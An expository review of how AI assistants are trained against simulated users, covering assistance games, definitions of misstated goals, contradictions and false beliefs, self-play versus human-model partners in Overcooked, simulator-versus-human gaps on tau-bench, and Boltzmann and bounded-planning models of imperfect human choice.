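# Training assistants against simulated principals who make systematic human-like mistakes

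## What a simulated principal is, and the ways it can be wrong

A simulated principal is a program that plays the part of a person while an AI assistant practises helping that person. The principal is whoever the assistant ought to serve, such as a customer who wants to change a booking, a programmer with a bug, or a player building a house in a video game. Economists use the same word for someone, such as an employer, who relies on an agent to act for them. Language model researchers usually call the program a user simulator. Most often it is an ordinary assistant model prompted to act as a user (a role-played simulator). Some groups instead train a language model further on what real users wrote (a fine-tuned simulator).

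An assistant that learns from whole conversations needs someone to talk to. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes this role as setting goals, giving context and reacting to what the system does. People could play it, but *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) points out that conversations with people are costly, hard to reproduce and hard to scale up for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) adds that simulators are safer, because nobody has to deal with a half-trained model. Simulators are also cheap. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tried seven language models as customers and put the cost of the customer's side at between 0.6 and 18 cents a conversation. With a model near the lower end, 64 practice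 conversations on each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $1,100. And because a frozen simulator stays the same from one run to the next, researchers can change one thing at a time, as Suh and colleagues did when they trained several assistants that differed only in the simulator used.

Real principals make mistakes. For example, a traveller must reach Lisbon by 7 p.m. on Friday and can choose from three flights, all non-refundable. One lands at 4 p.m. on Friday and costs €240, another lands at 11:30 p.m. on Friday and costs €150, and the third lands on Saturday morning and costs €90. The traveller first asks for "a Friday flight". A few minutes later, they demand the cheapest fare on the route, whatever the day, and tell the assistant to book it, believing the ticket is refundable. Only the afternoon flight arrives in time, but the first request also fits the late Friday flight, and the second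 would lead an obedient assistant to book the Saturday one. The designer of a simulated traveller has to decide whether it should behave like this.

### The assistance game

Most formal work on the subject starts from the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game between a "human or principal" and a robot, in which both receive the same payoff but only the human knows what earns it. They gave as one motive that people are prone to misstate their objectives. In the notation of Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, who used the game to train a building assistant for Minecraft, the parts are these:

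- *s* is the state of the world. For the traveller it holds the flights, the fares, the refund rules and the conversation so far.
- θ (theta) is the hidden goal: land by seven on Friday. The principal knows it and the assistant does not.
- π_H(a_H | s, θ) is the human policy, the probability that a principal with goal θ takes action a_H in state s. Here the actions are messages.
- π_R(a_R | h) is the assistant policy, the probability of each question, search or booking given the history h of everything the assistant has seen.
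- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the shared reward.

The game starts with a random state and goal. At every step, both players act, both receive the reward R, and the world moves to its next state. J(π_H, π_R) is the expected sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted. An assistant policy that maximizes J for a fixed human policy is a *best response* to that policy.

Fixing the human policy makes the human part of the assistant's environment. Laidlaw and colleagues recount a 2020 proof by Shah and colleagues that finding a best response to a fixed human policy is the same as solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem with a single decision-maker who can't observe some of the facts. Suh and colleagues apply this idea to conversation. Given the conversation so far and the assistant's reply, what comes next depends on how the user reacts, so the user is the rule that determines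 the environment's next state.

Designing the simulated principal therefore means designing the assistant's environment. After each message m, an ideal assistant multiplies its probability for every possible goal by π_H(m | s, θ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that 30 per cent of simulated travellers have an evening deadline, while the other 70 per cent would take any Friday flight and always say "a Friday flight". If the travellers with a deadline always mention it, the assistant can rule out a deadline when it hears "a Friday flight", and asking about the hour wastes a turn. If half of them leave it out and say "a Friday flight" too, the probability of a deadline after those words is 0.15/0.85, or about 18 per cent, and the question may well be worth asking. The flights, fares and goals are the same in both cases. The assistant learns to ask only in the second because the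 simulator makes half the travellers with a deadline leave it out.

Jain and Sandhu also found that an assistant's reward depends on the simulated customer. They ran one frozen assistant on 375 customer-service tasks with each of their seven simulated customers, and its mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796.

The reduction can leave out the human's efforts to teach the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected to earlier work that modelled the human as part of the environment, because a person modelled that way has no incentive to teach. In the full game, the human's and the assistant's policies can be chosen together, and the best pair may have the person explain, demonstrate or take a small loss now to convey what they want. A frozen simulator does these things, and makes mistakes, only if its designer has built them in.

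### Three mistakes

To define a wrong message, we need a standard for a correct one. Let F(m) be the set of goals a principal could have if they sent m as a finished instruction, knew the facts, and left out nothing relevant to the choice.

A *misstated goal* is a message m for which F(m) contains at least one goal but not θ. Someone who asks for "a Friday flight" and leaves out nothing relevant would accept any flight on Friday, including the one that lands at half past eleven. The traveller has a seven o'clock deadline and didn't mention it, so the real goal lies outside F(m) and the message misstates it by omission. The demand for the cheapest fare, whatever the day, directly conflicts with the goal.

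Brevity is harmless, though it can resemble a misstatement. "Lisbon Fri, land by 7pm" is curt, but θ is still in F(m). "I need a flight" is not a misstatement either. It visibly leaves the goal open, so any assistant can tell that it must ask, whereas a misstatement points the assistant to the wrong goal and gives no sign that anything is missing. Impatience and rudeness are also matters of manner. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) keeps manner separate. Its method starts from four traits of simulated users (terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity) and varies how they talk, while the task, the facts and the test of success stay fixed. Ambiguity is the borderline case, since a vague request can shade into one that leaves out something essential.

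A *contradiction* is a set of messages m₁, m₂, … for which no single goal lies in all of F(m₁), F(m₂), …. For example, a traveller might ask specifically to fly on Friday and then ask for the cheapest fare on any day, when the cheapest is on Saturday. If the second message were "the cheapest one, please", it would refine the first, and both would fit a single goal, the cheapest Friday flight. If θ has not changed and the principal has the facts right, every contradiction contains at least one misstatement, since otherwise θ itself would fit all the messages. However, a misstatement need not produce a contradiction. Contradictions are the only mistakes that an assistant can detect from the transcript alone, without access to θ.

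The assistant cannot tell from the transcript whether the principal has made a mistake or changed their mind. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the game in which the goal θ may differ from round to round, and the person sees its current value before acting. If the traveller's appointment moves to Sunday between the two messages, each message may be right for the goal at the time, even though the words could be identical to the muddled traveller's. Only the θ stored in the training environment distinguishes the two cases and determines whether the Saturday flight counts as a success. People who are still learning what they like also change their choices. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models such people and reports that an assistant that ignores their learning can do worse than no assistant.

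A principal with a *false belief* has a sound goal and sound wording but is wrong about the state. It acts as an accurate person with goal θ would if the state were ŝ, when the state is really s. This cannot happen in the standard game, because the principal sees s. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models such errors with a simulated person who remembers past observations imperfectly, infers from those memories where things probably are, and then chooses well given that conclusion. Its everyday example is someone who looks for a misplaced phone in several seemingly irrelevant places, a search that is sensible given what the person remembers but poor given where the phone is. Beliefs about how the world works, or about what the assistant has already done, can also be false. The traveller's readiness to book at once reflects a false belief too, since a hasty booking would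 cost little if the ticket were refundable.

A false belief and a misstated goal can produce the same instruction, but new information affects them differently. If the traveller orders an immediate booking because they think the ticket is refundable, they should withdraw the order on learning that it isn't, but that information would not reveal a deadline they had left out.

### Noise, malice and faults in the simulator

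In a single message, any of these mistakes can look like a random slip. Random noise is equally likely in every situation, so a second and third observation will usually correct it. A systematic mistake recurs, so an assistant that asks this traveller five times which flight to look for may get the answer "a Friday flight" five times and grow more confident each time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes this danger for any program that infers what people want from what they do: if a bias repeatedly keeps someone from an option they prefer, a program that accounts only for random noise may conclude that they don't prefer it. The paper gives the example of a smoker who smokes every day and wishes to quit.

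The definitions exclude malice. The assistance game gives both players the same reward, so the principal gains nothing by misleading the assistant. A customer who lies to get a refund is playing a different game, where the designer does not want the assistant to serve the customer's hidden goal.

Simulation also introduces a kind of error that nobody intended and that only looks like a human mistake. In one of Jain and Sandhu's tests, a language model playing a phone customer said it was switching off airplane mode but never did, so the phone stayed as it was. In the transcript this reads like a person with a false belief, but the task designer had assigned no such belief and the environment had no record of one. A mistake is usable for training when the environment records the truth alongside it, the real θ or the real s, and can score the assistant against that.

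All three definitions compare a message with what an accurate speaker would say, but an assistant in training hears only from the simulator. If every simulated traveller with an evening deadline says "a Friday flight", and no other traveller does, the assistant will learn that the phrase means an evening deadline. By the definition, these travellers misstate their goal every time, but this doesn't hurt the assistant's performance until it meets a person who doesn't use the phrase that way.

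### Three positions on the stand-in

Designers differ over what a simulated principal is for, and so over how many of these mistakes it should make.

Some researchers want a *reliable stand-in*, a simulator that keeps to a script containing a goal, a list of facts, and rules on when to disclose them. Jain and Sandhu score simulators on how well they keep to the script, and describe their measure as one of "contract adherence, not human realism".

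Other researchers want a simulated principal that makes mistakes the way people do, so that training resembles deployment. Phan and colleagues train theirs on human conversations and on 13 behaviours they found in those conversations, including hiding evaluation criteria and gradually changing requirements.

The remaining approach uses a wide range of simulated principals, without claiming that they are realistic, in the hope that an assistant that copes with all of them will also cope with people. The idea goes back to *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which varied textures, lights and camera positions in simulated scenes so that a vision model would work on real ones. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to partners by training an agent to play a cooking game as the best response to a frozen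 pool of other agents with different levels of skill.

The positions overlap more than their advocates' slogans suggest. A script can prescribe a mistake, for example by instructing the simulated traveller to leave out the hour until the assistant asks. A reliable stand-in must then not reveal the hour in its first line, which is the type of fault that Jain and Sandhu found most often. Their catalogue of faults also includes self-contradiction, but none of their 2,141 test criteria covers it. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) tries to combine adherence to a script with realism. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, argue for breadth because rare users cause critical failures more than average ones do. They also report that their deliberately varied populations matched the spread of real human traits better than populations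 designed to match it, so designing for breadth may also produce some realism.

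## How assistants fail after practising with partners who are too competent

The easiest way to give an agent a practice partner is to copy the agent. In self-play, two copies play a game repeatedly and both learn from the results. The method needs no data from people, and it has produced programs that rival or beat human experts at Go and StarCraft. But a copy is an unusually good partner because it has the same skills and habits as the agent, so it never does anything the agent would not do in its place. How much this matters depends on who does worse when a real partner behaves differently.

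### Who pays for a partner's mistake

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Ideally, self-play leads to a minimax strategy, which does as well as possible against the most damaging reply. If this strategy earns *v* against that reply, it earns at least *v* against any other, including a human opponent's blunder. However, training may stop short of a minimax strategy, and the guarantee doesn't help the agent take full advantage of a blunder.

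When both players receive the same reward, a blunder hurts both, whereas an opponent's blunder can help the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which the agent moves first and a human replies. In the competitive game, the agent picks the branch that would give it 3 against a good reply, but the human replies badly and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the branch that could give both players 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the lowest reward in the game.

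An assistant can fail even with a partner who doesn't blunder. Suppose two players must each choose left or right at the same moment, without talking. The team earns 10 if both go left, 9 if both go right, and nothing if they choose different sides. Two untrained copies of an agent choose at random, so left earns 5 on average and right earns 4.5. Learning therefore favours left, and the more often each copy goes left, the better left becomes for the other, so soon both always go left.

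If this agent is paired with a person who goes right 60 per cent of the time, going left earns 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, while going right would earn 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. Going right is better with any partner who goes right more than 10/19 of the time, or about 53 per cent. More self-play would not help, because the agent's copy never goes right. The agent also has no guaranteed minimum like *v*, and would earn nothing with a person who always went right.

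The figure of 60 per cent could describe two populations. If everyone chooses afresh each round with those odds, no assistant can average more than 5.4 a round. But if 60 per cent of people always go right and the others always go left, an assistant could watch the first round and then match the person, averaging 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 10 = 9.4 a round from then on. It can only learn to do this by practising with both kinds of partner.

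The person who goes right just has a different convention, and conventions that agents develop together can be much harder to guess than a preference for one side. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that trained together on the cooperative card game Hanabi and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. No human newcomer would immediately understand this. A copy is thus too good a partner both because it plays as skilfully as the agent and because it already knows the agent's conventions.

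### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to test the effect on people. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. The study used five kitchens, including one where the cooks easily collide and one where neither can serve a soup alone.

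Some agents trained by self-play. Others trained in a population, where agents play one another and mutated copies of the best replace the worst. For comparison, Carroll and colleagues built an agent that practised with a model of people. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and used half of them for behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict a person's next move from the situation. They then trained the agent by reinforcement learning with this network as its partner. They used the other half of the recordings to train a second network as a simulated test partner.

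The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the test partner they struggled to match a network that only imitated people. Some loss was unavoidable, because a clumsy partner limits what any team can score. Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the test partner to find out how much. It scored far higher than the self-play agents, so the partner's clumsiness explains only part of their loss.

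Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). It scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one, and would stand waiting for its soup to be delivered while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with the person until the person gave way.

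The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated test partner could not do. If so, a poor assistant can still score well with people because they adapt to it.

A network that imitates people behaves more randomly than a fully trained agent, so the experiment left open the possibility that any erratic partner would have been just as useful. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but acknowledged that practice in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

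### Partners of different skill

Strouse and colleagues came close to testing that possibility with Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no human data. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved each one before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. The different starting points lead to different conventions, and the saved versions have different levels of skill. A new agent then learned to play with all the frozen partners.

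To find out what the weaker partners contributed, they trained another agent with only the finished versions. The table gives the mean number of soups delivered per game with three kinds of unfamiliar partner.

| Test partner | Practised with all three versions | Practised with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Network imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
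| Untrained agent | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The second agent's low score with an untrained partner isn't surprising, since it had never met one. Its score also fell by more than half with the network that imitates people, which is more telling. Removing the weaker versions shrank the pool from 96 partners to 32, which may account for some of the drop. But variety mattered even at the smaller size. A pool of 32 finished partners with different network designs raised the three scores to 7.0, 8.6 and 3.2, still well below those in the first column.

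The pattern held with people. In a study with 114 participants, each of whom played with every type of agent, the agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play, by population training, or with a network imitating people (p < .001 for each). Participants also preferred it as a partner. The version trained without the weaker partners did significantly worse, which is the most direct evidence that practising only with experts produces a worse teammate for people.

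Human data may still be necessary, because the human model used as a practice partner in this study learned from very little of it. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and trained the model on half of that data. They suggest combining human-like partners with varied ones. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) takes a similar approach, training a model of partners first on a population of simulated agents and then on a limited amount of human play.

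Conventions matter as well as skill. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method that searches for partners who play well with themselves but badly with one another, a sign that they follow different conventions. In its *Overcooked* study, only an agent trained with such partners beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner, and the difference was narrowly significant (p = .045). The convention found by self-play worked well in half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered. In the rest, the agent needed to know others.

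### Partners who want something else

An untrained network's mistakes are close to random, and a half-trained network's mistakes come from its incomplete training. People often depart from the best strategy in consistent ways, which a pool like that of Strouse and colleagues can miss because every partner in it is learning to maximize the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen where cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are far away, so onion soup earns more, and every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool ended up cooking only onions. The agent that practised with them then ignored a person collecting tomatoes and put onions into the same pot, which made the soup worthless.

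Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each practice partner a private reward. If φ(s, a₁, a₂) counts events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, the partner's reward is the weighted sum

R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = w · φ(s, a₁, a₂),

where the weights *w* are drawn at random. One draw might produce a partner who loves tomatoes, and another a partner who keeps putting dishes on the counter. Each partner learns to maximize its private reward alongside an agent that maximizes the game's score. After removing near-duplicates, Yu and colleagues put these partners in a pool with an equal number of ordinary ones, and a final agent learns to earn the game's score with all of them.

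Yu and colleagues prove that for any human strategy that does not adapt to its partner, there is a private reward that accounts for it. This result is weaker than it may seem, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every strategy equally good and so accounts for all of them. In practice, the pool's coverage depends on which events the designer chooses to count, and Yu and colleagues list this need for domain knowledge as a limitation.

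In the tomato kitchen, the new agent scored 277.9 with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, while three rival methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3. The script was not in the training pool, but it is an extreme case, and the agent's advantage was smaller with people. Yu and colleagues divided 60 volunteers among five kitchens. In two simple ones, all methods scored about the same. The new agent did significantly better in a more complex onion kitchen, and in one with many possible orders it averaged 382.5 points against 317 to 324 for its rivals. In the tomato kitchen, it was the only agent that ever correctly added a tomato to a pot that already held some. When people chose onions there, it scored about as well as the others, so learning to work with unusual partners had done little to hurt its performance with the usual ones.

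Training with partners of varied skill therefore isn't enough when people have systematic habits that none of those partners share. This agent, however, is still trained to earn the game's points. The person's taste for tomatoes is a systematic mistake that the agent works around if the goal is points, but if the person really wants tomato soup, the taste is part of the hidden goal and points are the wrong measure of help. The same simulated partner can therefore represent a person with a bias or a person with a preference, depending on which reward is used to train the assistant.

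*Quantifying Assistive Robustness via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He et al., 2023) trained simulated people to make a physically assistive robot fail while still moving in a human-like way. By changing the balance between these two aims, it traced how badly the robot might do at each level of naturalness. A failure that requires bizarre movements will probably never occur in a patient's home, but robots can also fail when a person moves only slightly unusually.

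### Simulated customers and real ones

A model role-playing a customer is often similar to the assistant, though not identical, because both are assistant models. It is good at being a customer because it remembers its instructions, supplies the details and stays calm.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares people with simulators on τ-bench, a set of airline and retail customer-service tasks. A program marks each task by checking whether the database ends up in the right state. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer across the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent.

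The transcripts suggest that this is because people give less information than the simulator does and are quicker to correct the agent. People wrote three words or fewer in 29 per cent of their turns, against 1 per cent for a simulator built on GPT-4o. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The person typed only a name and a postcode, and the conversation took eight turns. The simulator gave the same facts in full sentences, added that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person said so bluntly, more than once, while the simulator apologized and asked the agent to add three bags to a booking for a different trip.

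These success rates come from the database check, and people often disagreed with it. They considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those that passed. The comparison between people and simulators is fair because the same check applied to both, but 63.6 per cent is not the share of people who got what they wanted. The participants were also playing a role, and may have cared less about the outcome than customers seeking a real refund.

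Phan and colleagues report a larger gap on τ-bench. Their figure for real users is also 63.6 per cent, but their figures for simulators built on three frontier models are 82.4 to 84.4 per cent. Some of this difference may come from using two different agents. They describe their agent as GPT-5.5, but participants in the earlier study talked to GPT-5.2. If they reused those conversations, the simulators talked to a newer agent than the people did, and that agent would probably have done better with people too.

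Simulators can also make the tasks too hard, so a low success rate doesn't show that a simulator makes human mistakes. In Phan and colleagues' comparison, two small Qwen models with no special training as users lowered the agent's success rate by 15 to 16 points relative to people. In the study with 451 people, all four fine-tuned simulators also produced lower success rates than people did. The study attributes this to the simulators' trouble following a complicated role. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

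The direction of the error can change from task to task with a single simulator. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulator. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. They then scored each task by how many times the agent succeeded in five runs with a GPT-4o simulator, picked three tasks at each possible score from zero to five, and gave these 18 tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

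On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with participants in the United States. On tasks with 60 per cent success in simulation, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with these participants. These errors partly cancel out across all six levels, where the average is 50 per cent in simulation, by construction, and was 45.2 per cent with the participants.

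How Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks may explain part of the result for the hardest group. A task that the agent completes one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing five runs in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some tasks were probably in that group only by chance. But chance is a poor explanation for the drop from 60 to 39 per cent. The agent averaged 67.8 per cent over all retail tasks with this simulator, so new simulated runs of the tasks that scored 60 would tend to score higher, if anything. With only three tasks at each level, the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

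The gap also depends on who the principal is. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white participants who spoke Standard American English, and 39.4 per cent with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was almost 19 points. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A simulator that looks slightly too easy to work with on average may be much easier than some of the people the assistant will serve.

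Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and judged who had caused each failure. They blamed the user alone for 62.2 per cent of the failures with people and the agent alone for 24.5 per cent. For the failures with simulators, the figures were 40.0 and 48.9 per cent. An assistant trained with such simulators would get less practice at recovering from a principal's mistakes.

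### From a gap in scores to harm in training

The *Overcooked* studies trained agents with different partners and then tested them with people, so they can show that the choice of partner caused the difference in performance. The τ-bench comparisons kept the agent fixed and changed the user, so they show that simulated scores can mislead, but not that an assistant trained with those simulators would serve people worse. Phan and colleagues also trained agents, and those trained with their human-trained simulator beat those trained with GPT-5.5, but they tested the agents with nine other simulators rather than people.

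There are two good reasons to expect harm. Customers who always volunteer the order number give the assistant no reason to learn to ask for it, just like the travellers who always mention their deadline. Easy customers can also remove the learning signal. Phan and colleagues used a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every attempt succeeds equally, none scores above the average, so none is reinforced.

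Still, the size of the gap doesn't measure the harm. In the game of left and right, suppose an assistant practises with a partner who goes right 90 per cent of the time. It learns to go right and earns 8.1. With the real person, who goes right 60 per cent of the time, its score falls by a third, to 5.4. But right is also the best choice with the real person, so practising with the unrealistic partner did no harm.

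Suppose that the practice partner goes left 54 per cent of the time. Going left earns 5.4 and going right earns 4.14, so the assistant learns to go left. With the real person, this assistant earns only 4. But its training score of 5.4 equals what the best possible assistant would earn with the real person, so the simulator would look perfectly calibrated if only average scores were checked.

A human-like success rate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a simulator to teach the right behaviour. The best response to the simulator must also be a good response to people. The most direct way to check this is to test the trained assistants with people, as Suh and colleagues did with 283 participants.

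## Formal models of people who plan and choose imperfectly

An assistant in training learns the best response to whatever human policy its designer supplies. To make that policy err as people do, the designer can start with a perfect decision-maker and weaken it, most simply by adding random noise. Richer models limit how far ahead the simulated person plans, distort how they judge outcomes, or give them lasting habits. Some also learn from recordings of real people.

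### Boltzmann rationality

Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that people choose better options exponentially more often. Let Q_θ(s, a) be the total reward that a principal with goal θ can expect from taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. The principal then takes that action with probability

π_H(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q_θ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_θ(s, b)),

where the sum covers every available action b, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person chooses well.

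Suppose that one flight is worth 10 to a traveller and another is worth 8. At β = 1, the traveller picks the better flight 88 per cent of the time, and at β = 0.2 only 60 per cent. At β = 0 the traveller chooses at random, and as β grows the chance of picking the better flight approaches 100 per cent. Mistakes become rarer as the difference in value grows. If the worse flight were worth only 5, a traveller with β = 1 would pick it less than 1 per cent of the time.

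The formula has a single parameter and needs no recordings of people, provided the designer knows the reward. But it can't describe someone who keeps making the same mistake. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who walks to work by the same route four days running, although another route is better. If the formula gives the worse route a 12 per cent chance each day, the probability of the person taking it on all four days is about 1 in 5,000. The forecast for the fifth day is still 12 per cent, because it depends only on the current state, not on what the person did before.

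Lowering β doesn't solve the problem, since even at β = 0 a person chooses the worse of two options only half the time. An observer who relies on this model and doesn't know the walker's goal will therefore conclude that the walker likes the longer route, the same error as in the example of the smoker. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces β with a function of the state, β(s), so that the model can describe a person who is careful about flights and careless about hotels. But as long as β(s) isn't negative, the model still can't describe someone who chooses the worse of two options most of the time.

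### Limits on planning

Boltzmann rationality also leaves out how hard the best option is to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with a maze that contains two stars. The agent prefers the orange star and goes to it when the route is easy to find, but settles for the blue one when the route takes longer to find. The best route is equally long in both cases, so the Boltzmann formula cannot explain the difference.

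Their remedy is to treat a choice as the result of a search that may stop early:

π_H(a | s, θ) = Σ_k p(k) π_k(a | s, θ).

Here k is the number of search steps, π_k gives the person's choice probabilities after k steps, and p(k) is how often they stop after k steps. Mistakes that come from stopping early are systematic, because they occur when finding the good option takes more steps than the person searches. For example, a traveller who compares fares but never reads the refund rules will choose badly only when a cheap ticket has bad rules.

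This model predicted 44 per cent of the next moves of five simulated maze-walkers, who looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead, while a Boltzmann model predicted 20 per cent. The test favoured this model because Jacob and colleagues had generated the walkers' moves with the same kind of search. The model predicted 44.2 per cent of real chess players' moves, only slightly more than the 43.8 per cent predicted by a rival that varied a different setting of the search. The fitted search budgets do make sense, though, because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move.

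The same idea applies to what people say. In one of the paper's tests, a speaker describes one of three colours for a listener to pick out. A careful speaker considers how the listener might misunderstand, and may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is also purple. A model of a speaker who never does this fitted the weakest pairs of players, while stronger pairs seemed to do it some of the time. Here too, the paper's model was no better overall than the Boltzmann version at predicting which colour the speaker meant. A traveller makes a similar error by asking for "a Friday flight" without considering that the assistant will find two.

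*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to long sequences of actions. The simulated person plans by searching through possible situations up to a random limit, then acts on the most promising partial plan. They plan again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. In one example, the person wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key works only once. They use their first key on a door that brings them closer to the gem, without realizing that they need to collect two other keys. The mistake is irreversible, but it still reveals which gem they wanted.

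Because the randomness is in the planning, a single small planning budget can produce several related wrong steps in a row, whereas a Boltzmann model treats each one as a separate mistake. In another example, the person walks towards one key and then turns back for a second, which makes sense only if they want the blue gem. The Boltzmann observer still gave a high probability to the yellow gem, because its model allows the turn to be random noise.

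Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to guess the goal as they watched ten such paths, six of which included a detour or a failure. The planning model's guesses correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. This shows that the model interprets mistakes much as human observers do, but not that it makes mistakes as people do. A small test on paths that five people had produced is more relevant to that question. Three-quarters of the way through a path, the model's top guess was right 79 per cent of the time in the gem maze, which has three possible goals, and 73 per cent of the time in a word-building game with five.

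### Biases in the planning equation

People also misjudge the options they do consider. A perfect planner values each state with the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [r_θ(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

For each action a, the planner adds the immediate reward r_θ to the value of each state s′ that might follow, then averages these sums, weighted by the probabilities P. The factor γ (gamma), which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The planner chooses the action with the highest average. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates a range of biased people by changing one part of this equation at a time.

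| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting person |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Replace it with Boltzmann choice | Makes random slips |
| The probabilities | Multiply each by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescale | Optimistic if ω is positive, pessimistic if it is negative |
| The probabilities | Raise each to a power n and rescale | Overestimates their control over chance if n is above 1 |
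| The rewards | Shrink large gains and losses, and multiply losses by c | Fears losses more as c grows |
| The discount γ | Lower it | Gives little weight to the future |
| The number of steps | Stop after h steps | Ignores everything beyond step h |

For example, a traveller can take a seat worth 4 or go on standby, with a 20 per cent chance of a seat worth 10 and otherwise nothing. Standby is worth 2 on average, so a rational traveller takes the certain seat. An optimist with ω = 0.2 multiplies the chance of success by e², or about 7.4, and treats it as 65 per cent after rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Standby then seems worth 6.5, so the optimist always chooses it.

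The optimist in effect has a false belief about the odds. Chan and colleagues also include hyperbolic discounting, which can make people reverse their preferences as a reward gets closer. In a conversation, an equation like this could determine what the simulated traveller orders, while a language model puts the order into words.

### What a mistake can reveal about the goal

A biased person can be easier to understand than a rational one. Suppose an assistant watches hungry travellers at an airport to learn how much each likes the soup at a café. Forty per cent of travellers value the soup at 0, 50 per cent at 1, and 10 per cent at 5. A restaurant farther on serves a meal that everyone values at 4.

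Rational travellers stop at the café only if the soup is worth 5 to them. When one of them walks past, the assistant can't tell whether the soup is worth 0 or 1, and its best guess is 1. Overall it guesses right 60 per cent of the time.

Short-sighted travellers don't think ahead to the restaurant, so they stop whenever the soup is worth anything to them. If one walks past, the soup must be worth 0 to that traveller, and if one stops, the best guess is that it is worth 1. An assistant that correctly treats these travellers as short-sighted guesses the soup's value correctly 90 per cent of the time.

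Now suppose the assistant mistakes the short-sighted travellers for rational ones. It takes every stop as proof that the traveller values the soup at 5, although five out of six people who stop value it at 1. When people walk past, it guesses 1, but the answer is always 0. It is right only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it ignored the travellers and always guessed 1.

Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They generated 20 small random worlds, let simulated biased people with known goals act in them, and measured how much probability an ideal observer assigned to the true goal. For every bias except distorted rewards, there was at least one strength at which the person's first 30 steps revealed more about their goal than a rational person's did.

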